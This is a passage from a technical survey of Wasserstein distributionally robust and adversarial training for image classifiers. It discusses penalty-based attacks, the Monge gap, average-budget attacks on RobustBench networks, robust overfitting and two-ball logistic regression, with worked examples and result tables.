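σ² bounds the variance of the gradients, Δ bounds how far F starts above its minimum, and M bounds how fast the gradient of F changes with θ. B bounds how fast ∇_θL changes with the input, and δ is the error left in each attack. The first term shrinks like 1/√T, as in ordinary training of a non-convex model, but the second does not shrink with more steps. An inexact attack therefore limits the final accuracy, especially when γ is barely above K. The theorem guarantees a point where the gradient is small, but the parameters at that point may not be the best.

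### A certificate and its sampling error

Any price gives an upper bound on the worst loss, so the method also gives a certificate. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the following holds for all θ, ρ and γ at once:

sup over Q with average cost at most ρ from P of E_Q[L] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + εₙ(t).

The left side concerns the unknown population, while the first two terms on the right depend only on the training data. The last term pays for the difference between them. For a model with d parameters and losses of at most A, and with some regularity in θ, it has the form

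εₙ(t) = b₁·√(dA/n) + b₂·A·√(t/n),

where b₁ and b₂ are constants. It does not depend on how many distributions the ball contains, but it grows with the size of the model. A network with a million parameters and 60,000 training examples has √(d/n) ≈ 4, which is more than most losses of interest. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical use.

The certificate is tightest at the budget the training attack used, ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖². Each φ_γ is the loss at x̂ᵢ minus γ times the squared distance moved. Adding γρ̂ to the average of these terms cancels the penalties and leaves the average loss on the attacked training examples. The bound is linear in ρ and becomes looser as ρ moves away from ρ̂.

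Sinha and colleagues also suggest applying the duality bound directly to a set of test examples. This removes εₙ(t), but the bound then covers only attacks on those examples. Both versions of the certificate require finding the global maximum for every attack. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed φ_γ is too small and the bound may be false.

### Small attacks and large ones

Sinha and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with a known best answer. They drew points in the plane from a standard Gaussian, labelled them by whether they lay inside a circle of radius √2, and removed those close to the circle. About 70% of the remaining points were inside, so moving the boundary outwards protects more points than it exposes. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 4 and 2 units at γ = 2, and compared the result with those of ordinary training and one-step adversarial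 training under a matching budget.

Their method pushed the boundary furthest out. With ELU units the boundary was also evenly round, as the symmetry of the data suggests it should be, while with ReLU units it was lopsided. On test data, the certificate almost equaled the worst loss near ρ̂, though Sinha and colleagues left εₙ(t) out of this comparison.

The MNIST experiment trained a convolutional network with ELU units, using 15-step attacks and a penalty weight of 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average length of an image vector. At this weight, the attack's objective had a single peak for 98% of the training images. The network and four comparison networks, one trained ordinarily and three adversarially, all classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Under projected gradient attacks with small budgets, the network made the fewest errors of the five, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits.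 When a stronger attack succeeded, the altered digit tended to look like the digit the network predicted.

The advantage did not last as attacks grew. When the penalty on changing the images was halved, more than 10% of them lost the single-peak guarantee and the methods became harder to tell apart. Compared with networks trained against large ℓ∞ attacks, the network trained by Sinha and colleagues did better on unaltered digits and under imperceptible changes, but worse under large changes, especially ℓ∞ ones. They accept that for large budgets their method is one more heuristic. They doubt that large ℓ∞ attacks are a useful test, because such attacks can make an image unreadable to people.

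Staib and Jegelka found a similar ranking in their MNIST experiment. They kept the W₂ limit instead of replacing it with a penalty, because no simple formula gives the penalty that corresponds to a desired radius. Their algorithm stores a perturbation allowance for each training example and redistributes the allowances within each batch, so that easily attacked examples receive more. With a training radius of 0.1, their one-step version was competitive with Sinha and colleagues' method and their multi-step version was better, but ordinary multi-step adversarial training did best.

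The test attack in that comparison had the same limit on every image, which favoured ordinary adversarial training. Staib and Jegelka suggest that training against an average budget may make a model less robust to a pointwise attacker in exchange for protection against the stronger attacker with an average budget. They also suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution. When they raised p, the stored allowances clustered around 0.1 and the results approached those of one-step adversarial training, as expected from the theory.

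Sinha and colleagues had more success with a control task in which the physics changed at test time. A program had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, an attacker shifted the state that followed each action and was penalized for doing so. After training, the researchers changed the pole's mass or length by a factor of 2, or gravity by a factor of 5, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

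| Environment | Steps balanced, ordinary training | Steps balanced, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

### A high price makes a weak attacker

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, argues that the condition behind these guarantees defeats their purpose. If the penalty weight γ is large enough to leave a single peak, the attacker can hardly move the inputs. At a peak, the slope of the penalty cancels the slope of the loss, so no input moves further than the steepest slope of the loss divided by 2γ. As γ grows, the attacked examples approach the originals and the method approaches ordinary training.

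The problem appears on the toy data with a smooth loss. Suppose the classifier has the score 10x, which keeps the boundary at 0, and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−10yx)), with y = ±1. The curvature of this loss is at most 25, so the penalty weight has to be at least 12.5. At that weight, the best attack on the point 0.4 moves it only to 0.392, still far from the boundary. At a weight of 5, the best attack moves it to −0.6, but there is now a second, much lower peak at 0.378, and gradient ascent from 0.4 stops there.

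For large networks, nobody knows how large the penalty must be for the guarantee to hold. Even the steepest slope of a network is NP-hard to compute, and upper bounds on it reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. According to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, bounds on the curvature are probably at least as bad. The penalty of 0.37 on MNIST is consistent with this, because an upper bound on K has to cover every possible input, whereas Sinha and colleagues estimated the curvature at the training images, on a small network that their training had made smoother. Even in that setting, halving the penalty removed the guarantee for a tenth of the images.

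At the lower penalties used in practice, each attack is a separate search that can stop at a poor local maximum. In two or more dimensions, the attacks can also waste perturbation budget in a way you can see only by comparing them.

Suppose an attack sends input a to a′ and input b to b′. Sending a to b′ and b to a′ instead produces the same two attacked inputs, and the same total loss if a and b share a label. If the exchange shortens the total squared distance, the original attack paid too much for its result. A best attack never leaves such a saving, whether the exchange involves two inputs or a longer cycle of them. This property is cyclical monotonicity. For two inputs it requires

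(a′ − b′) · (a − b) ≥ 0,

so the attacked inputs may not lie in the opposite direction from the originals. On a line this only means that the attack preserves the order of the points, and separate gradient ascent does so if its steps are small enough.

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* gives an example in the plane where running ascent on each point separately fails. The loss has two long hills, one of height 200 centred at (6, 2) and one of height 500 centred at (−6, −2), and the penalty weight is 3. Ascent from a = (−1, 1) ends on the lower hill at a′ = (2.17, 1.98), and ascent from b = (1, −1) ends on the higher one at b′ = (−3.96, −2.00). The inner product of a′ − b′ = (6.13, 3.98) and a − b = (−2, 2) is about −4.3.

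The attack moves the inputs a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping their destinations reduces this to 28.0, so nearly a quarter of the original total is unnecessary. The paper calls the average excess per input, here 4.3, the Monge gap. It proves that an attack falls short of the best possible penalized loss by at least γ times this gap. In the example, the shortfall is at least 12.9.

The real shortfall is much larger, because the best attack sends both points to the higher hill. Sending a to b′ gives a loss of 468 and a penalty of 53, for a net gain of 415. Sending it to its own destination, a′, gives only 159 − 33 = 126, so leaving a on the wrong hill reduces the attacker's net gain by 289. Correcting the exchange alone would recover less than a tenth of that.

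A poor attack can also stop training. The paper builds a one-parameter model around the same two hills and chooses a constant in the loss so that the gradient is zero at the two points where separate ascent ends. The parameter then never leaves its starting value, although that value is not a minimum. A better attack gives a non-zero gradient, so training continues.

### Attackers that share what they find

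One remedy, multi-start particle ascent, lets the examples in a training batch use each other's attacked versions. It alternates between moving each example to whichever of the batch's current attacked versions has the highest loss, after subtracting a penalty for distance, and running gradient ascent from there. In the example with two hills, point a jumps to b's starting point and then climbs the higher hill. Repeating the first step at the end ensures that the attack on the batch is cyclically monotone.

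With a large enough batch, this method comes close to the best attack with high probability for any positive penalty on the change, provided the data have a density positive everywhere. But the batch size that the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of input values, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

The other remedy trains a second network to be the attacker. It uses Tyrrell Rockafellar's theorem that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or, where the function has a kink, one of its subgradients). In one dimension, this means that a convex function has a rising slope. The attacking network computes a convex function ψ of the image, and the attack replaces x by ∇ψ(x). To keep ψ convex, the weights between the network's layers have to be positive, so the designers pass them through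 an exponential. Training alternates between improving ∇ψ and improving the classifier.

To test both remedies on CIFAR-10, the team trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered images for 200 epochs, then against each attacker for 50 more with a penalty weight of 30. They evaluated it using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on every image, so these scores are not comparable with the record at 8/255. The last column averages over 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

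| Attacker in training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.12% | 0.20% | 81.92% |
| Same ℓ2 limit on every image | 90.05% | 50.26% | 79.89% |
| Separate ascent at a price | 90.08% | 48.86% | 79.20% |
| Unconstrained network | 89.46% | 44.27% | 77.26% |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 83.23% |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.77% |

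Both remedies gave higher accuracy than the other adversarial methods on all three measures. Training took about six times as long with the convex attacker as with the fixed limit, and about five and a half times as long with multi-start ascent.

Lower transport cost is a less certain explanation for the improvement from multi-start ascent. Pydi and Jog's lower bound of zero at an ℓ2 radius of 3 implies that the cats and dogs they compared are more than 6 apart. With a penalty coefficient of 30 on squared distance, adopting the attacked version of an image 6 away incurs a penalty of 30 × 36 = 1,080, far more than any plausible gain in cross-entropy. Images of the same class are probably not much closer, apart from near-duplicates, so exchanges should almost never improve the objective. Separate ascent also had a measured Monge gap of only 0.0008, which lowers the objective by 0.024 when multiplied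 by 30. Multi-start ascent took 30 steps of a fixed size, while separate ascent took 20 of varying size, which may account for part of the difference.

The comparison between the two attacking networks is better evidence for the convex design. They had the same depth and width, and the convex one led to a robust accuracy 13 points higher. However, the convex network's map may help for reasons other than its lower transport cost, because a convex function also restricts the attacker to smoother, more regular changes.

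The control experiment suits the theory better, because the attacker changes only two numbers, the pole's mass and length, and the samples in a batch lie close together. Training used masses from 0.05 to 0.2 and lengths from 0.25 to 0.75, with a penalty of 1. Over 1,000 trials of up to 1,000 steps each, the program trained against the convex attacker balanced the pole longest in every environment, and the one trained with multi-start ascent came second. The lead was largest with a heavy pole, a short pole or strong gravity, all outside the training conditions.

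## Uneven attacks on published robust image classifiers

Most published robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 were trained against a pointwise attacker. Even researchers who trained against an average budget mostly tested their networks with the same limit on every image. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead attacked the networks on RobustBench with an average budget.

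### Larger steps where the gradient is larger

Their attack rests on a formula for small budgets, which they adapt from work by Daniel Bartl and co-authors. Let V(ε) be the worst expected loss over the W_p ball of radius ε, with p above 1, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

V(ε) = V(0) + ε·G + o(ε), where G = ( E_P[ ‖∇ₓL‖_*^q ] )^(1/q),

and o(ε) is an error that shrinks faster than ε. The norm ‖∇ₓL‖_* is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance moved. Under an ℓ2 limit it is the ordinary length of the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, because the attacker can change every colour value at once.

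The formula follows from a small budgeting problem. Moving an input by a short distance s raises its loss by at most about s·‖∇ₓL‖_*. The attacker wants the largest average of these gains, while the average of s^p must stay at or below ε^p. By Hölder's inequality the best possible average is ε·G, and the attacker gets it with the steps

s(x) = ε·( ‖∇ₓL‖_* / G )^(q−1).

For two equally likely inputs with gradient norms 1 and 3, p = 2 and radius 1, we get q = 2 and G = √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.24. The steps are 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45 and 3/2.24 ≈ 1.34, and the average of their squares is 1, as the budget requires. The average gain is (0.45 × 1 + 1.34 × 3)/2 ≈ 2.24, compared with (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for equal steps. If both norms were 2, uneven steps would have no advantage over equal ones.

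For p = ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every input moves by ε. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this is exactly the fast gradient sign method. The formula also lets the attacker choose the budget directly, whereas in the penalty method the attacker sets a penalty weight, which then determines the budget.

### Attacking the leaderboard

The one-step attack moves each test image by s(x) in its best direction. The multi-step version adapts the projected gradient attack and uses 50 steps in these tests. It replaces the usual projection with a step that scales all the changes down by a common factor when their average exceeds the budget.

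The choice of loss matters much more here than for a pointwise attacker. Cross-entropy keeps rising on an image that the network already gets wrong, so the attacker goes on spending budget there. A pointwise attacker can ignore this, because a change to one image takes nothing from the others. Bai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with ReDLR, a rectified version of one of AutoAttack's losses. On a correctly classified image it is

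−(correct score − best rival score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

and on a misclassified image it is zero, so the gradient vanishes there and the image stays put.

The table gives average accuracies over the RobustBench networks, with p = 2 for the uneven attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, same limit on every image | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Average budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
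| Average budget, AutoAttack's loss without the correction | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Average budget, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The W₂ ball contains every pointwise attack of the same radius, so the true accuracy under an average budget cannot exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack. The 79.00% accuracy is therefore an overestimate caused by a weak attack. With ReDLR, accuracy is 12 points lower than under AutoAttack for ℓ∞ and 14 points lower for ℓ₂.

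The networks' ranking by accuracy also changes. The largest network by Zekai Wang and co-authors had the highest pointwise accuracy in the ℓ∞ test, 70.69%, but fell to 55.17%. It was overtaken by a network that Sven Gowal and co-authors trained on 100 million generated images, which fell only from 66.11% to 59.34%. A 2020 network by Chen and co-authors fell from 51.56% to 29.66%.

All of these are upper bounds on the true accuracy, and probably loose ones. An attacker that follows the gradient wastes part of its budget moving images that never cross the boundary, unlike the knapsack attacker on the toy data.

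The pointwise results in the same paper indicate how large the waste is. The original network trained with TRADES classifies 84.92% of unaltered images correctly, 78.96% at radius 2/255, 71.15% at 4/255 and 53.08% at 8/255. Suppose an attacker changes each image by the smallest of these radii at which an attack succeeds. In units of (1/255)², the average squared change is at most

5.96% × 2² + 7.81% × 4² + 18.07% × 8² ≈ 13,

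and the budget is 8² = 64. An attacker with an average budget can thus do everything the pointwise attacker does for a fifth of the price. The rest would pay for moving another 20% of all images by 16/255. The gradient-based attack left this network at 40.05%, only 13 points below its pointwise accuracy.

The calculation works for any classifier. The number of images an attacker can cause to be misclassified on a given average budget depends only on how far each image is from its nearest mistake, and pointwise accuracy at every radius gives the distribution of these distances. So we can compute accuracy against an average budget from a curve of pointwise accuracies, without a new kind of attack.

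### Fast bounds that can fail

A full attack takes hours, so Bai and colleagues also derived two quick estimates of R, the share of its original accuracy that a network keeps under attack. The one-step attack gives an upper bound on R.

For the lower bound, let A be the accuracy without an attack, C the average loss on correctly classified images, and W the average loss on misclassified ones. If every new mistake raised an image's loss from C to W, new mistakes could make up at most a share (V(ε) − V(0))/(W − C) of the images. Since W − V(0) = A(W − C), this gives

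R ≥ 1 − (V(ε) − V(0))/(W − V(0)) ≈ 1 − ε·G/(W − V(0)).

Both bounds together take between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for 100 images, where AutoAttack takes from 3 to 40 minutes.

The bounds are tight against pointwise attacks of small radius. At 2/255, the 2019 record holder on CIFAR-10 keeps 94.3% of its accuracy, which falls between the bounds of 93.1% and 94.9%. But at 8/255, the lower bound for some networks is higher than the accuracy measured with AutoAttack, so it is not valid. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the linear formula, which underestimates the loss at that radius.

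They tested the bounds for average budgets only up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius, and the results vary widely. At that budget, the same record holder keeps 95.8% of its accuracy under the multi-step attack, and the bounds are 84.2% and 97.6%. The bounds are 21 points apart for a network by Tianyu Pang and co-authors, but only 5 points apart for one trained with MART, a 2020 method that gives more weight to images the network is unsure of.

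The narrow interval for the MART network is misleading because its lower bound is too high. At a budget of 1/510, the bound implies that the network keeps at least 96.0% of its 87.51% accuracy, or 84.0% of the test images. But a pointwise attack of radius 2/255 reduces accuracy to 82.15%. This attack only needs to change the 5.36% of images on which it succeeds, so its average squared change, with pixel changes measured in units of 1/255, is 5.36% × 2² ≈ 0.21, which is within the budget of 0.5² = 0.25. The same arithmetic contradicts the published lower bounds of at least two other networks.

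The theorem itself holds only in the limit of small budgets, and it assumes that small attacks hardly ever succeed. An average budget strains that assumption. Suppose images lie at all short distances from the decision boundary, with a share ρ of them per unit of distance. Moving everything closer than t across the boundary costs ρt³/3 in squared distance. Setting this equal to ε² gives new mistakes on a share

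ρt = (3ρ²ε²)^(1/3)

of the images. This grows like ε^(2/3), so an eighth of the budget still does a quarter of the damage. The lower bound lets the damage shrink in proportion to the budget, and for small budgets that is too fast. For pointwise attacks the share is simply ρε, which may be why the bounds do better there.

Bai and colleagues say they have no theoretical guarantee for the range of budgets in which their approximations hold, but they regard the experiments as overwhelming evidence that the approximations hold in the usual range. Their own tables contradict this for the lower bound under average budgets.

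### Fine-tuning against an average budget

In 2025, Bai and colleagues turned the attack into a training method. They kept the form of the TRADES loss but gave the attacker in its penalty term an average budget:

min over θ of { E[ L(f(x), y) ] + β · max over couplings of E[ L(f(x), f(x′)) ] }.

Here f(x) is the network's output, β is 6, and the couplings are those with a root-mean-square change of at most 8/255. The attack uses ReDLR to choose x′, but training lowers the cross-entropy version of the penalty, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and provides no gradient for training on them.

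The method works on 512 images at a time, which makes an average over the whole training set awkward to compute. Before each batch, it estimates G on a random tenth of the training images. It then gives the batch a budget proportional to the batch's own value of G, so batches with steep gradients receive more.

Training this way from scratch would take a lot of computation, so the team fine-tuned five already trained networks for up to 20 epochs, using only original CIFAR-10 images. The first two, the original TRADES network by Zhang et al. and a network by Chen and Lee, had been trained only on those images. Gowal et al. had added other photographs to their training data, while Cui et al. and Wang et al. had each added 20 million generated images.

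| Network | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2019 | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| Gowal, 2020 | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
| Cui, 2023 | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
| Wang, 2023 | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

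Accuracy against the average budget rose for all five networks. Pointwise robustness improved for the two networks trained without extra data but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, although the abstract reports that it stayed at its original level. Bai and colleagues suspect that returning to the small original data set caused the losses, and they propose training from scratch against both attackers at once.

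The gains also depended on the settings. The team tried eight combinations of learning rate, update rule and trainable layers for each network, and the table shows the best. Seven of the eight lowered the accuracy of Gowal's network against the average budget. Retraining only the last layer worked best for the two networks with generated images, but it lowered both kinds of robust accuracy on the TRADES network.

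All the robust accuracies in the table come from 20-step gradient attacks, which are weaker than AutoAttack. The TRADES network scores 57.05% here and 53.08% under AutoAttack. More seriously, training and testing used nearly the same uneven attack. Cui's network gained almost 5 points against that attack and lost 2 against the pointwise one. It may have become harder to fool at large radii, which would help against any attacker with an average budget, or it may have learned to resist only this way of dividing the budget. Pointwise tests at several radii would distinguish these explanations.

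### A larger set or a softer search

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) had already expressed several training losses in one formula. The TRADES penalty requires each attacked image to be paired with its original, but a distribution over attacked images alone loses this pairing. The framework therefore starts from triples (x, x, y) that contain the image twice. The attacker can move the first copy at a finite transport cost, but changing the second copy or the label has infinite cost. Ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART then differ only in the loss they assign to a triple. If moving the first copy further than ε also has infinite cost, the formula reduces to the usual pointwise form of each method.

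Their own versions replace this hard limit with a cost that rises steeply beyond ε. A change of size d has cost d up to ε, and ε + (d − ε)/τ beyond it. With the value of τ they recommend for CIFAR-10, the cost rises about 64 times as fast beyond ε as within it. Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty per unit of cost, but here it rises after a batch whose average cost exceeded ε and falls after one whose average was below ε.

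This improved all three methods under pointwise attacks. For a small CIFAR-10 network tested on 1,000 images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.5% to 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training, from 49.1% to 49.9% for TRADES and from 48.2% to 49.1% for MART. On a larger network and the full test set, ordinary adversarial training gained 0.9 points and TRADES gained 0.6.

The new attacker can reach more distributions, which might explain the gains. Bui and colleagues checked this by running ordinary adversarial training with larger hard limits, because 78% of pixel changes exceeded the nominal radius of 0.031 by the end of training with the soft limit. They averaged the improvement across gradient attacks at six radii from 8/255 to 20/255.

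| Training | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Hard limit 0.034 | 0.75 points |
| Hard limit 0.037 | −0.07 points |
| Soft limit around 0.031 | 3.08 points |

A larger radius accounts for at most a quarter of the gain. Moving some images further than others can hardly account for the rest. No pixel change exceeded the nominal radius by more than 10%, and the largest change in an image was 0.034 on average, so almost every image moved by the same amount and the attack was nearly pointwise. The remaining gain must come from how the search runs. Bui and colleagues suggest that attacks find better local maxima when their steps aren't clipped at the radius, and *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) likewise describes the method as relaxing a hard limit to a soft penalty. The slow growth of the radius during training could also have helped.

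The main experiments don't include an attack that limits the average change across images, but the accuracies at six radii are enough to estimate its effect. Suppose again that an attacker changes each image by the smallest tested radius that works, starts with the images that need the smallest changes, and must keep the root-mean-square change across images within 8/255.

| Loss | Accuracy left, hard limit | Accuracy left, soft limit |
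|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| TRADES | 22.7% | 24.7% |
| MART | 23.3% | 25.1% |

The true values can only be lower. The soft limit helps by about two points, no more than expected from its effect on pointwise attacks. For TRADES, an average budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy about as much as a pointwise radius of 15/255. These small networks differ from those on RobustBench, but the TRADES network there has a similar pointwise accuracy, and its accuracy of 40.05% under the gradient-based attack is probably far too high.

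*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, from 2020, has the attacker learn a distribution of changes around each image, with a reward for spreading that distribution out. Despite the word "distributional" in its name, the method limits the changes to each image separately and does not share a budget across images.

### Who has an average budget

The budget is an average, so it makes sense only for an attacker who has many inputs and a cost that adds up across them, not for someone who wants to get one altered photograph past a classifier. A seller of counterfeit goods, for example, might retouch thousands of product photographs to get them past a filter, and lose a few sales with every visible change. The seller would retouch the easy photographs lightly, change some of the others more, and give up on the hardest. If the cost grows in proportion to the change, the right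 set is a W₁ ball. A W₂ ball fits better if buyers mind one large change more than several small ones.

A limit on the average change is a poor model of an attacker who has to stay unnoticed. A W₂ budget of 8/255 allows changes of 80/255, almost a third of the full colour range, to one image in a hundred if the other 99 are untouched. Anyone looking at that image would see the changes. Large changes also make it less certain that the label still applies, so part of the accuracy lost at these budgets may not be due to errors by the network.

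Bai and colleagues mostly defend the larger set on other grounds. They connect it to performance on unseen data and to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the right probabilities. In that reading, the ball describes how wrong the data might be, and there need not be an attacker.

A more realistic attacker might face both a limit on the change to each image, because people look at the images, and a limit on the average change across images, because changes take effort. For the TRADES network with a per-image limit of 8/255, the limit on the average would rarely matter. Causing every misclassification possible within the per-image limit takes a root-mean-square change of at most 3.6/255 across images, so a limit on the average at or above that level does not reduce the harm.

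## Training data that are a finite sample or have been altered

Adversarial training centers its W∞ ball on the training examples, but a test-time attacker perturbs new inputs drawn from the population distribution P, which may lie outside the ball.

Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 and half at 10, and a sample contains them in the ratio 52 to 48. Turning the sample distribution Pₙ into the population distribution P requires moving 2% of the mass a distance of 10, so W∞(Pₙ, P) = 10, while W₁(Pₙ, P) = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. An attacker with radius 0.5 who perturbs the population produces distributions that are, in W∞, at most 0.5 from P and therefore at least 9.5 from Pₙ. The W∞ ball of radius 0.5 around Pₙ contains neither P nor any attacked version of it.

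The same problem arises with photographs. The ball of radius 8/255 around the CIFAR-10 training images contains only distributions whose images all lie within 8/255 of a training image, and a new photograph is almost never that close to any training image.

Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* that a larger radius does not help much, because it would usually have to be so large that the model becomes far too cautious. If two points are 10 apart, for example, the radius would have to be 10, which lets the attacker swap them. If the points have different labels, no radius is enough, because an attacker who cannot change labels cannot correct the sample's class proportions.

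A W₁ ball handles wrong proportions better, but in d dimensions the W₁ distance between a sample and its population typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d). In 10 dimensions, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples. An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, describe balls large enough to contain P as overly conservative. They prove that a radius of order 1/√n can be enough for losses with bounded slope and data with light tails. A ball that small usually does not contain P, but its worst loss still exceeds the population loss, up to smaller terms, because the ball adds a margin of roughly the radius times the typical size of the loss gradient.

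The allowance for sampling error should shrink as the data set grows. The attacker's radius does not depend on the number of examples, so sampling error and the attack need separate allowances.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* how much sampling error damages adversarial training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 and cut the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of attacked test images correctly. By the end of training, this figure was only 48.6%, although the network's loss on attacked training images had kept falling.

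They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient attacks with an ℓ∞ limit.

| Data set | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

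In ordinary training, a network can usually memorize its training set without losing accuracy on unaltered test images, so researchers had become used to training for as long as their computing resources allowed.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% that had made TRADES look like a substantial advance. TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end. They picked the best point using the test images, which slightly inflates the early-stopped results. Larger networks, penalties on large weights and standard ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images did improve on it, though the accuracy then fluctuated a lot from one pass to the next.

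Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, offer a partial explanation. A model fitted to a sample has, on average, a lower loss on that sample than on new data. They prove that adversarial training widens this gap by adding a positive term, which they call the adversary shift.

Comparing two networks trained on independent samples shows where such a term can come from. The first network has a higher loss on the attacked images used to train the second than on its own attacked training images, because it was not trained on them. Its loss rises further at test time, because the attacks are then computed against the first network instead of the second.

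This argument concerns models that minimize the training loss exactly. It explains why there is a gap, but not why robust accuracy starts to fall halfway through training.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Robust classifiers may also need more data than standard ones. Ludwig Schmidt and co-authors proved in 2018 that the difference can be large, using two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. Inputs with label y = ±1 have mean yμ, where μ is unknown and its coordinates have magnitude about 1. The noise in each coordinate has variance σ², a small multiple of √d.

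A learner can average yᵢxᵢ over n examples and use the result w as the weights of a linear classifier. With a single example, each weight is mostly noise, but the errors in the d weights largely cancel in the sum w·x, so the classifier is still accurate on unaltered inputs.

Under an ℓ∞ attack the errors no longer cancel. The attacker lowers the correct score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and a noisy weight has an average size of about 0.8σ/√n. The correct score is about d on average, so the attack overwhelms it unless

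0.8·ε·σ/√n < 1, or n > 0.64·ε²σ².

The right side is of order ε²√d. With 100 million coordinates, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, training on one example gives an error of 0.003% on unattacked inputs, but withstanding the attack requires more than 100 examples. Schmidt and co-authors proved that no learning method does much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any classifier learned from them gets nearly half of the attacked inputs wrong.

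They also gave a case where the extra data are unnecessary. If every coordinate is either −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of −1 and +1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. The number of examples needed for robustness depends on both the data and the kind of classifier. CIFAR-10 seems closer to the case where extra data are needed, since extra images account for much of the progress there.

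### Two Wasserstein balls for logistic regression

Selvi and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error to logistic regression, a linear classifier with loss log(1 + exp(−y·β·x)). An attacker with radius ε can lower y·β·x by at most ε‖β‖_*, where ‖β‖_* is the fastest rate at which β·x can change per unit of distance. The worst loss at an input is therefore

L_ε(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y·β·x + ε‖β‖_*)).

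They then take the largest average of L_ε under any distribution in a W₁ ball of radius ρ around the training distribution. Changing a point's label counts as moving it a finite distance κ, so the ball can contain distributions whose class proportions differ from those of the training data. If the ball contains the population distribution P, this largest average is an upper bound on the population's adversarial loss.

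This worst loss is easy to compute. With γ as the price per unit of transport cost, and the same norm for the attack and the transport, it equals

min over γ ≥ ‖β‖_* of { γρ + (1/n) Σ max[ L_ε(xᵢ, yᵢ), L_ε(xᵢ, −yᵢ) − γκ ] }.

Finding the worst case in this formula never requires moving an input, because L_ε rises by at most ‖β‖_* per unit of movement and the penalty per unit is at least that large. The only choice left for each example is whether to flip its label. The training problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best β.

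Selvi and colleagues make the set smaller by intersecting the ball with a second one around auxiliary data, such as synthetic records or data from another region. Suppose the only possible inputs are the points 0 and 10. A ball of radius 0.4 around the 52/48 sample allows the share at 0 to be between 48% and 56%. A ball of radius 0.6 around auxiliary data with a 45/55 split allows 39% to 51%. The intersection allows 48% to 51%, which still includes the true 50%. For a classifier that errs only at 0, the worst-case error drops from 56% to 51%.

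Choosing the second radius requires some knowledge of how far the auxiliary source is from the true one. If the radius is too small, the intersection can exclude P or be empty. The new problem is also NP-hard, so Selvi and colleagues solve a convex relaxation. They report better results than benchmark methods on standard data sets. In the experiments they choose the radii by cross-validation, which does not ensure that either ball contains P.

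### Moving examples and reweighting them

The Kullback-Leibler divergence suits wrong proportions better, because the distance between the points does not matter. For the 52/48 sample,

KL(Pₙ, P) = 0.52·log(0.52/0.5) + 0.48·log(0.48/0.5) ≈ 0.0008,

whether the points are 10 apart or 10,000. The divergence also limits how likely such a sample is. The chance that n independent draws put at least 52% at the first point is at most e^(−0.0008n), or 0.03% for n = 10,000.

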